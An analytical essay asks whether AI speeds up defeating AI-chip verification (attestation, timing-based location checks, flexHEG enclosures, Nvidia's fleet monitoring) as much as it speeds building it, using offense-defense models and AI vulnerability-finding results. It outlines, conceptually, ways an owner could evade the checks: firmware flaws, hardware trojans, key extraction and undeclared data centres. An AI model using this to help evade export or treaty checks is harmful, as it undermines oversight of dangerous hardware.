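# Whether AI that speeds the building of chip verification equally speeds defeating it

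## What chip verification is and who would try to defeat it

Chip verification means checking where AI chips are and what work they do, when their owner may be lying about either. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies run by the thousand to train AI models and serve them to users. Governments have two uses for these checks. The United States bars the sale of its most powerful chips to China, and would like to know whether chips sold to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, are still there. If rival states ever agree to limit how they develop AI, each will want evidence that the other is complying. AI can help engineers design and test the checks, but it can also help a chip's owner find ways past them. Whether these effects cancel out depends largely on what the checks consist of and what it takes to break one.

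Suppose a data centre holds 20,000 AI chips, and its owner has promised not to train any model above an agreed size. The owner says the chips only answer customers' queries with an existing model. An inspector walking the aisles learns very little, because racks that train a model look the same as racks that serve one. The owner's staff supply the logs and could falsify them. The contents of the chips' memory would show whether the owner is telling the truth, but they include the owner's models and its customers' data, which no company or ministry will give to a rival's inspector.

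In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say an inspector has to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either in the building she is inspecting or in one she hasn't been told about. They consider only large operations, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. They outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified for hardware checks, but expect these checks to remain circumventable until researchers make substantial progress.

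### Other things called verification

Chip companies use the word "verification" in a different sense, to mean running a design in simulation repeatedly to find mistakes before it goes to the factory; "design checking" is a clearer name for this. Computer scientists often use the word to mean formal proof, in which a computer checks, line by line, a mathematical argument that a design or program meets its specification on every possible input.

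Chip verification checks whether a particular chip in a particular building still contains the circuits it was designed to have, and whether its owner has drilled through the packaging. One such circuit decides whether a piece of software carries a valid signature. To check the circuit's design, engineers feed it many good and bad signatures and watch for a wrong answer. A formal proof rules out wrong answers altogether, provided that the specification is right. Neither method can show whether a particular chip has been altered, but chip verification depends on both, since a check made of faulty circuits and faulty code is easy to get around.

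### How an on-chip check works

Chip verification starts with a secret number, the private key, which the chip's maker places inside each chip during manufacture, for instance by burning a pattern of tiny fuses. The maker also records the matching public key. The chip can sign a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. Nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce such a signature, so each chip has an identity that holds as long as its private key stays inside.

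Secure boot comes next. When the chip powers up, it first runs instructions from memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Those instructions load the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's own controllers, and check that it carries the maker's signature. The chip halts if the signature is invalid. Otherwise the firmware starts and checks the next piece of software in the same way, and so on up the chain. If one piece does its check badly, nothing loaded after it can be trusted. Signed firmware can also have flaws. An old version with a known security flaw still carries a valid signature, so makers add counters that stop a chip from going back to it.

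As it boots, the chip also computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each piece of software it loads. Changing even one bit of the software changes the fingerprint.

In attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip uses its key to sign that number along with its fingerprints, then sends the result back. The signature establishes which chip replied, and the random number rules out a recording of an older reply. The verifier then compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware. These messages pass through the owner's equipment. Intel's documentation for its attestation service, for example, describes software on the server that collects the evidence through the GPU's driver and passes it on. The owner can block or delay the chip's reply, but any change to it would invalidate the signature.

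The inspector now knows that the chip is genuine and that it started with approved firmware, but not whether the job it is running is permitted. For that, the chip would have to keep a trustworthy record of its jobs, and someone would have to analyse the record without exposing the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues list this among the open problems. Even with firmware that everybody trusts, it is hard to establish what a workload is if its owner has disguised the code.

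Location needs the same signed reply plus a clock. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from 2025, sets out the method as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance *d* of the server, where

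*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

and *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometres, and in practice nearer 100, because light moves more slowly in optical fibre. Say the landmark stands in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 750 kilometres away, which leaves room for Singapore and southern Thailand but for no part of China. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres off, and a reply from there could not arrive in under 16 milliseconds.

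An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but nobody can speed up the reply. A relay near the landmark does not help, because it still has to wait for the distant chip to sign. An owner could make the chip look closer by copying its private key to another machine near the landmark, so the location check is only as reliable as the protection of the key.

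Location verification is cheap, at least on paper. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update would cost possibly less than a million dollars. They put the number of new landmark servers at 100 to 500, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A demonstration on the H100, a chip from the dominant maker Nvidia, needed only servers from Google's cloud. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

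### Checks that sit beside the chip

Verification is awkward to build into an AI chip itself because the chip has tens of billions of transistors, its design is a trade secret, and its maker built it for speed. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to put verification in separate hardware that can be simpler and open to inspection.

The design has two main parts. The guarantee processor works alongside the AI chip, monitors how the owner uses it, and checks that use against agreed rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model. The secure enclosure is a physical casing that protects the hardware against tampering. In principle, only a signed statement that the chip kept to the rules has to leave the enclosure, so the owner's models and data stay private. The same hardware could also enforce the rules by refusing to run forbidden jobs. Under the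 proposal, the whole system would be open source so that both sides could audit it. It would also be updatable, so that the parties could change the rules or repair a flaw without replacing the hardware, but this would give attackers the update channel as another target.

Other proposals monitor unmodified chips from outside, using network taps that copy the data passing along a data centre's cables and analog sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues think the main advantage of these devices is that inspectors could add them to chips already in service.

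### An adversary that owns the hardware

In chip verification, the main potential attacker is the chips' owner, whereas in most computer security the owner and the defender are on the same side. A bank, for example, wants its servers to be secure, and its staff can disconnect a remote attacker when they notice something wrong. The owner of the chips holds the hardware, decides who enters the building, and can study the chips for their whole service life, usually several years. An owner of 20,000 chips could also ruin 200 of them in a laboratory, losing one per cent of its computing power, and might learn how to defeat verification on the other 19,800.

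The owner may also be a state, or be backed by one. Baker and colleagues ask for checks that work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing. Such a state has laboratories and intelligence services, and it can pressure employees and suppliers. It may also have helped make the chips, and their paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip checks.

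The prover, the party whose chips are inspected, also has reason to fear that the verifier's device is a spying tool or a remote off switch. Chinese authorities raised questions of this kind about Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia stated that December that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A device that both sides will accept probably needs a design that both sides can read. If so, the circumventer, whoever tries to defeat the check, will have access to the design from the start.

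Many of those who would try to defeat verification are much weaker than a state. Grunewald told Transformer that in the usual smuggling pattern, a shell company or distributor in a third country imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Such a smuggler only has to beat a location check, and perhaps only for as long as it takes to wind up the shell company. A check could therefore be good enough for export control but useless for a treaty.

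### Four kinds of defeat

A circumventer can exploit a mistake in the firmware or in the chip's logic. If the code that checks signatures accepts an invalid one, the owner of the 20,000 chips may be able to load altered firmware, train the forbidden model and keep sending attestations that look normal. Every chip of that type has the same flaw, so a circumventer who finds it once may be able to use it on all of them, at least until the maker issues a fix. If the mistake is in the circuits, a full fix may be impossible for chips already made, because nobody can change the circuits after the design freeze.

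Hidden circuits, which engineers call hardware trojans, must be added before the chip leaves the factory. Someone at the design company, the factory or a supplier makes a small alteration that later helps the attacker, for example by weakening the protection of the private key. A smuggler couldn't do this, but a state with influence over a supplier conceivably could. One remedy would be to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research task.

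In physical tampering, an attacker who has the chip opens the package, interferes with the running circuit, or measures side channels, which are physical behaviours such as power use or timing that leak information. The attacker usually wants the private key. Unlike a firmware flaw, a key taken from one chip does not normally unlock the next, so the cost per chip matters a great deal.

The owner can also evade the check without breaking it. It might train the forbidden model on chips that no verifier knows about, while following the rules at the declared data centre. Or it might hand over false evidence, such as code and data prepared to pass for the declared job. Better security inside the declared chips does not prevent training at a hidden data centre.

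### What is in use now

A commercial monitoring product has begun to do part of this work. In December 2025 Nvidia presented the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool that let data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. By November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip smuggling draws scrutiny*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI. The requirement is meant to let the Commerce Department audit which chips these providers have and where the chips are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia says the tool already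 covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The tool relies on a small program, the agent, which runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service without changing anything on the machine. Nvidia's technical description of the product describes an integrity check based on attestation. The agent collects measurements signed on the GPU, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with a file of expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass is decent evidence that the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered. The check works only on the two newest supported generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest it. The H100 location demonstration suggests that this limit comes from the service rather than the chip.

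The evidence for location is weaker. Nvidia's software groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* had customers assign each machine to a zone by hand. In later versions, according to the Nvidia *Inventory* page, the agent provides a label that the operator supplies when enrolling the machine. Either way, the prover declares its own location. Customers can download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. According to the Nvidia *Reports* page, the signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the operator entered the correct location.

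The location check may not rely only on the label. Reuters reported in 2025, as Tom's Hardware relayed, that the software can also estimate a GPU's position from signal delays between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. That would be an improvement if the GPU itself signs the timed reply. A delay measured only to the operator's server locates a server, and the GPU may be somewhere else. Looking up a machine's internet address is weaker still. A virtual private network or a proxy can easily fool that method, according to Krishnan, Smith and colleagues' *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard. Nvidia has not said which method the audits will use or when the obligation starts, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio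 per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nor has it disclosed any penalty for providers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though it plans to inspect customers' sites in person.

On recent hardware, the inspector in the data centre could establish that the enrolled chips are genuine and that their firmware is in order, and she would have a statement of where they are. She could see from the readings how hard the chips are working, but not whether they are training or serving models, or who is renting the machines. Chips that the owner never enrolled would not appear at all.

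Congress may legally require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to contain or come with a mechanism that reveals diversion to countries such as China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, but the company has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet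 passed.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it allows physical measures as well as technical ones, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. If that wording survives and the department accepts audits as sufficient, an exporter could comply without any check inside the chip.

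## The symmetry argument and what equal help means

Suppose an AI model can read a chip's firmware and point out the mistakes in it. The engineers who build a location check can run the model on their code before they release it. The owner of the 20,000 chips can run it on the same code afterwards, hoping for a mistake that the engineers missed. The symmetry argument generalises from cases like this. It holds that AI able to build chip verification helps defeat it just as much, so the balance between the two sides does not change. It has four premises:

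1. Building a verification mechanism and defeating it draw on the same skills.
2. Skilled work is what limits both sides.
3. Both sides have equally good AI when it matters.
4. Breaking the mechanism defeats the verification.

Both sceptics and supporters of chip verification can use the argument, sceptics against those who expect AI to rescue it and supporters against those who expect AI to ruin it. The version here is a reconstruction, because a literature search found no publication that states all four premises, though several writers give one or two.

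### Where the premises come from

The claim about shared skills has the most published support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developed for defence may also speed up attack. One of its examples is software that looks for vulnerabilities, which attackers can run as easily as defenders. For hardware, the survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes an emerging practice in which language models expose weaknesses in a chip design and help engineers repair them. In one study it covers, Ahmad and colleagues prompted several models to propose fixes for a set of security bugs, and the fixes were better than those of earlier automatic repair tools.

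NYU Tandon's *AI tools can help hackers plant hidden flaws in computer chips* describes one team's work on both designing and attacking chips. The researchers first used ChatGPT to help design a working microprocessor. They later ran a contest over two years in which entrants used generative AI to plant flaws in open-source chip designs. Two undergraduate teams with little background in chip design or security planted flaws that standard scoring rated medium to high in severity. But both projects involved writing a design. An owner trying to extract the private key from a finished chip needs different skills, such as opening the package without destroying the circuit, and the contest did not test those.

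Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of the flexHEG proposal, is the best source for the claim that skilled work is the limit. They think a state that openly abandons a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws. If AI can do much of that work, the search becomes cheaper and faster. But the study also says that how far a hardware attack can spread depends partly on the equipment available and the time and money needed to modify each chip. Matthew Rosenquist likewise writes in *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation*, a 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, that hardware attacks need specialised skills and sometimes very expensive tools. Even if AI supplies the skills, an attacker would still have to buy any tools the attack needs.

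When people assume that both sides have equal AI, it is usually to keep the analysis simple. The assumption is reasonable if both sides can rent the same AI models at the same time, but it fails if a chip's designers finished their work before those models existed.

The premise that breaking the mechanism defeats the verification is most plausible for checks inside the AI chip. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort that could extend to replacing millions of chips, such checks will have unrepairable design flaws that let owners bypass them. They allow that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough, but treat the problem as a reason to move verification into separate hardware.

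Layering several checks makes an adversary less likely to get past all of them, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The number of chips an adversary must compromise also matters. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised device may be enough to steal sensitive data, whereas escaping a licensing limit might require modifying thousands or millions. They want the system to be secure enough that most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. By that standard, verification could remain effective despite an attack that takes a year of laboratory work and compromises only one chip.

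### The same knowledge can help one side more

Even if both sides use the same skills, they may not benefit equally. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. Its framework applies fairly well to AI tools, because a model that finds flaws gives its user the kind of knowledge that a published paper might.

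They also ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can apply it, and how easily knowledge gathered for defence can be used for attack, which they call transferability. Transferability is high for detection systems, since anyone who knows how a detector works can avoid it more easily. They cite Grover, an AI model built by a University of Washington team to write fake news articles. When the team ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept the ones that passed, the detector was less accurate on these unless it had first been trained on many of them. The owner of the 20,000 chips could do something similar with a copy of the program that decides whether a job counts as training. Transferability can also be close to nil, as in their example of a uranium centrifuge blueprint, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

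For the defender, much depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system. Doing that would have required changing the locks in buildings all over the world.

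A flaw in a chip's firmware is like a software bug, whereas a flaw in its circuits is like the master-key lock. The same AI model might find either. But if it finds a circuit flaw after the design freeze, the circumventer can use it to break in, while the defender has a warning and perhaps a partial workaround in firmware.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to actors who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. The same is probably true of AI tools that help people defeat chip verification. A smuggler who could never have found a firmware flaw may gain a new ability, while a state with its own laboratories might have found the flaw anyway and mainly saves time. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because helping weaker ones also counts as harm.

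### Three meanings of "equally"

People who agree that AI helps both sides equally may still disagree about what will happen. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings that security writers have given to the balance between attack and defence, including the extent of the damage and how difficult or efficient each side's work is. In the symmetry argument, "equally" has at least three meanings.

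Equal help can mean that AI speeds up skilled work by the same factor for both sides, so that a month of work takes a tenth of a month for builders and circumventers alike. It can also mean that AI shortens the calendar time of both projects, from start to finish, by the same proportion. Or it can mean that AI's help to builders lowers the chance that somebody breaks the mechanism by as much as its help to circumventers raises it, leaving the overall chance unchanged.

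If both sides use the same skills and have equally good AI, their skilled work should speed up by roughly the same factor. For calendar time to shrink in the same proportion, skilled work must also make up the same share of both projects. The premise that skilled work limits both sides guarantees equal shares only if nothing else takes any time. Showing that the chance of a break stays the same requires knowing how many flaws there are, how hard they are to find, and what happens to them after they are found. None of the four premises covers this.

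Scholars of war have made a similar assumption. Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance between attack and defence as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that the attacker needs to win, for example $3 million to $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition assumes that if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million just beats $2 million. They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. If it can afford to wall only half the border, the wall is not much use, because the attacker can go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall can cover the whole border and the attacker may fail. If doubling both budgets can change who wins, so can multiplying both sides' skill by ten.

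### An example in calendar time

Suppose it takes 36 months to build a new verification mechanism into a chip, including 12 months of skilled work such as design, coding and analysis. The other 24 months go to steps that AI does not speed up in this example, such as waiting for the factory and testing physical samples. A circumventer needs 12 months to break the finished mechanism, including 10 months of skilled work. Now suppose AI makes skilled work ten times faster for both sides.

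The builders' 12 months of skilled work shrink to 1.2, and the total falls from 36 months to 24 + 1.2 = 25.2. The circumventer's 10 months shrink to 1, and the total falls from 12 months to 2 + 1 = 3. Building is now 1.4 times faster and breaking 4 times faster, though skilled work sped up by the same factor of 10 on both sides.

In general, if skilled work makes up a share *s* of a project and AI makes it *F* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

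1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*F*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Here *s* is one third for the builders and five sixths for the circumventer. However good the AI gets, it can make the builders at most 1.5 times faster and the circumventer at most 6 times faster, because the months of waiting remain.

The result depends on the kind of project, as two more invented cases show:

| Project | Months before AI | Of which skilled work | Months with a tenfold speed-up | Times faster |
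|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a mechanism into a chip | 36 | 12 | 25.2 | 1.4 |
| Breaking it, mostly by analysis | 12 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking it, mostly by laboratory work | 12 | 2 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Writing, testing and releasing a firmware fix | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

If the break consists mostly of laboratory work, AI speeds up building more than breaking. Finding out how much of a real physical attack AI could take over requires experiments. Firmware fixes benefit more from AI than new chips do, because skilled work makes up a larger share of them.

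Real estimates suggest that the builders' row is roughly right. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all leading AI chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips without it would still be in use. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, they estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced AI work until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Chips with the new hardware would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total to displace those without it. If AI eliminated the time spent on design and manufacturing, 2.7 to 3.9 years would remain, so the whole process would be at most about twice as fast. Petrie and Aarne expect add-on devices for existing chips to arrive sooner, and firmware changes sooner still, though firmware has to rely on the security the chip already has.

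The harm to the defender from the lost months depends on how long the check has to hold. Suppose the builders start on a new version as soon as they release the last one, and each new version immediately replaces the old one. Before AI, the mechanism works for 12 of every 36 months, or a third of the time. With AI, it works for 3 of every 25.2 months, or about an eighth. If the check has to hold for only two months, because an inspection follows, the circumventer is too slow in both cases. But a smuggling ring that needs six months to move its chips and close its shell company would have failed before AI and succeeds with it.

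### Why faster search can cancel out

So far, circumventers have always succeeded in the end. In practice, their success depends on which flaws the builders leave, and builders with better AI should leave fewer. Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) gives conditions under which equal help leaves the rate of successful attacks unchanged. Anderson asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more, since it makes flaws easier for everyone to find. AI that speeds up everyone's search for flaws raises the same question.

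Take a large program with many bugs. Each bug *i* has a rate *εᵢ*, which is roughly the chance that an hour of random testing will reveal it. Testers remove every bug as soon as they find it. After *t* hours, bug *i* is still there with probability exp(−*εᵢt*), so the program fails at an average rate of

*E*(*t*) = Σ *εᵢ* exp(−*εᵢt*)

After *t* hours of testing, testers have probably removed the bugs that are easy to find, and the very obscure bugs hardly ever cause a failure. Most failures come from bugs in between, with rates near 1/*t*. After 10,000 hours of testing, for instance, most failures come from bugs that take about 10,000 hours to find.

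The failure rate falls as testing goes on, which puts a ceiling on it. By time *t* the testers have found at least *E*(*t*) × *t* bugs on average, because that is how many they would have found had they worked at today's lower rate from the start. They cannot have found more than the *N*₀ bugs that the program began with. Therefore

*E*(*t*) ≤ *N*₀/*t*

Anderson reaches a ceiling of this form through an analogy with thermodynamics. He then argues that *E*(*t*) × *t* stays close to a constant *K* over a wide range of testing times, so the failure rate is about *K*/*t*. This happens when bugs are equally common at every scale of difficulty, with as many that take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. The number of bugs with rates near *ε* is then proportional to 1/*ε*, and adding up their contributions gives

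∫ (*K*/*ε*) × *ε* × exp(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

*K* measures how good the code was to begin with: the better the code, the lower *K*.

Now let AI make everybody search *L* times faster. In *t* hours the builders do what used to take *Lt* hours, so an attacker working at the old speed would find flaws at a rate of only *K*/(*Lt*). But the attacker now also gets through *L* old hours of searching in every hour, and finds flaws at a rate of

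*L* × *K*/(*Lt*) = *K*/*t*

The *L* cancels. With *K* = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, for example, an attacker finds a flaw about once every 2,000 hours. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, an attacker working at the old speed would need 20,000 hours to find each remaining flaw. The faster attacker does that much searching in 2,000 hours, so the rate of finding flaws stays the same.

Some evidence supports the slow improvement that the formula predicts. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s found that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it runs for 100,000 hours between failures. Anderson's 2005 chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, also cites Eric Rescorla, who studied databases of reported vulnerabilities and found that discovering vulnerabilities hardly depletes the stock of them. Each product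 had between a few dozen and a few hundred vulnerabilities, which Anderson considers enough for a statistical argument. These products were on the scale of Windows and Linux, but the designers of a flexHEG guarantee processor hope to make something much simpler.

### Where the assumptions fail for chips

In the 2005 chapter, Anderson explicitly assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. He never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. He sees the theorem as a way to direct attention to how a particular system departs from them.

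Immediate repair is the least realistic of these for chip verification. Even for ordinary software, the IBM study found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Anderson recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing internally over which department was to blame. Testing removes flaws from a circuit only until the design is frozen, so any AI that arrives later speeds up the circumventer's search with nothing to offset it.

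Attacks can also be far from independent of one another. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with cryptographic processors, which had been in use for about 20 years with hardly anyone outside the payment industry studying them when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson says the technology ended up largely ineffective. The same could happen to verification chips, since few outsiders have had a reason to study them so far. One successful attack would show where to look for the next.

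Attackers also choose where to search. Anderson compares them to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather at any one bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. The owner of the 20,000 chips could put all its effort into the code that checks signatures. Anderson adds that concentrating helps only if the attacker is better than the defender at picking the right place. The builders of a verification mechanism presumably also know that the signature check matters most, so the attacker's freedom to choose a target may not hurt them much.

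The assumption that there are many bugs is different, because failing to meet it can help the defender.

### A small pool of flaws

Suppose the mechanism is so simple that it starts with only *N* flaws, all equally hard to find. A single searcher without AI finds each flaw at rate *r*. The builders test for a time *T* before release and fix whatever they find, and AI makes both sides *L* times faster. Each flaw survives testing with probability exp(−*LrT*), so about *N* exp(−*LrT*) remain at release. The circumventer finds each of these at rate *Lr*, which gives a total rate of

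*LrN* exp(−*LrT*)

The *L* in front is the help to the circumventer, and the *L* in the exponent is the help to the builders. The two do not cancel, so the rate rises with *L* until *L* = 1/(*rT*) and then falls. The product *rT* measures how thorough the testing would have been without AI. If *rT* = 1, the builders test for as long as it takes to find an average flaw, and if *rT* = 0.1, they test for a tenth as long.

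With *N* = 10, the circumventer finds flaws at these rates, as multiples of *r*:

| Speed-up *L* for both sides | Thorough testing (*rT* = 1) | Brief testing (*rT* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 37 |
| 50 | practically zero | 3.4 |

The same fivefold speed-up cuts the circumventer's rate to less than a tenth in one column and more than triples it in the other. With brief testing, AI would have to make both sides about 37 times faster to leave the circumventer worse off than without AI.

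Suppose a searcher without AI needs 20 months on average to find a given flaw. If builders test for 20 months, a circumventer then finds a remaining flaw about every five months. When AI makes both sides five times faster, the circumventer finds one about every five years. If builders test for only 2 months, the same speedup takes the circumventer from one flaw about every two months to one about every three weeks.

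A circumventer may need only one flaw, so testing may have to remove all ten. With thorough testing, the chance of removing them all rises from 1 per cent without AI to 93 per cent with a fivefold speed-up. A product with thousands of flaws, ranging from easy to very hard to find, could hardly improve this much, because some obscure flaw would always remain.

This model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It assumes that builders fix every flaw they find before release, that no fix creates a new flaw, and that all flaws are equally hard to find. The last assumption is a strong one, because a single flaw 100 times harder to find than the rest would probably survive testing and then determine how long the mechanism lasts. When all flaws are equally hard to find, the failure rate stays below Anderson's ceiling of *N*₀/*t*, but it drops much faster than *K*/*t* once builders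 have found most of the flaws.

A large pool does not guarantee that the help cancels out either. Anderson gives an extreme example that favours the attacker, in which a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who has tested for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having removed that bug. This example fits the formula for equally hard flaws, with *rT* = 0.001. Equal help from AI would therefore favour the attacker until both sides were 1,000 times faster. Further speedups would favour the defender, but the attacker would stay better off than at the start until both sides were about 9,000 times faster.

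### Attackers gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same rise and fall from a different model. They count zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. With attacker's effort *A* and defender's effort *D*, neither greater than *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with

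*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of finds.

If there are 10 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker expects to find 0.9 zero-days with one unit of effort each. That number peaks at 2.5 with five units each and falls to zero with ten, because the defender has then found every flaw. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, and each one that only the attacker finds is a way in. As effort grows, the defender finds a larger share of the flaws. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and applies it to automated tools for finding vulnerabilities by treating a better tool as extra effort on both sides.

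In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers' prospects peak when the defender has found half the flaws, compared with about 63 per cent in the small-pool model. The gap comes from how the models treat repeated search. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender can find the last flaw as easily as the first, whereas random testing in the small-pool model spends more and more of its time on parts of the design that have no flaws left. Their formula counts the flaws an attacker collects over a period, while the small-pool formula gives the rate at which a circumventer finds them just after release. It is reassuring that attackers' prospects rise and then fall in two such different models, but this result depends mostly on an assumption they share, that the number of flaws is limited.

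Equal effort might also lead both sides to the same flaws. If builders and circumventers run similar AI models, the models may spot the same mistakes, which the builders can fix before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defender, and they think the flaws found by highly optimised tools may overlap more than those found by human searchers. The cash-machine processors failed because of a different kind of correlation, in which finding one flaw made it easier to find others. AI could plausibly increase both kinds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, because extra effort helps attackers at first while overlap favours defenders.

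In Garfinkel and Dafoe's more general model, attackers eventually lose ground if the defender can cover every possible line of attack and if full coverage of any line makes an attack along it fail. For firmware flaws, coverage means finding and fixing the flaw, so both conditions could hold. They also describe a case where defenders probably never catch up, in which a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and if both sides double the number they fire, twice as many missiles get through. The interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to stop every missile.

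Physical tampering may be closer to the missile case than to the firmware case. Suppose each attempt to extract a key from a chip has a fixed chance of getting past the chip's sensors, regardless of what anyone learned from earlier attempts. If AI lets the owner make ten times as many attempts and the verifier check ten times as many chips, but the checks are no more reliable than before, about ten times as many attempts succeed. But for an owner who must never be caught, each extra attempt also adds to the risk of exposure.

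Defenders can find every flaw only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. Anderson expects newly added code to cause most of the unreliability in software that keeps growing. A mechanism that does one job and never changes could in principle run out of flaws. But the flexHEG design is meant to change, and every revision of its rules adds new code for both sides to search. If the parties revise the rules every few months, the builders have only that long to test each version, and when testing is brief, a moderate speed-up for both sides helps the circumventer.

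## Finding flaws in firmware and chip logic, and proving them absent

The premise that builders and circumventers use the same skills looks most plausible for finding mistakes in code, because both sides search the same code for the same mistakes. In 2026 several organisations published results from using AI models to do this.

Most of these results come from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their search method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a bug, with a demonstration, or said that it had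 found nothing. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old.

Either side could run this search on a chip's firmware. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's ability to general progress in coding and reasoning, which they think makes it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. They did not train it specifically for such work.

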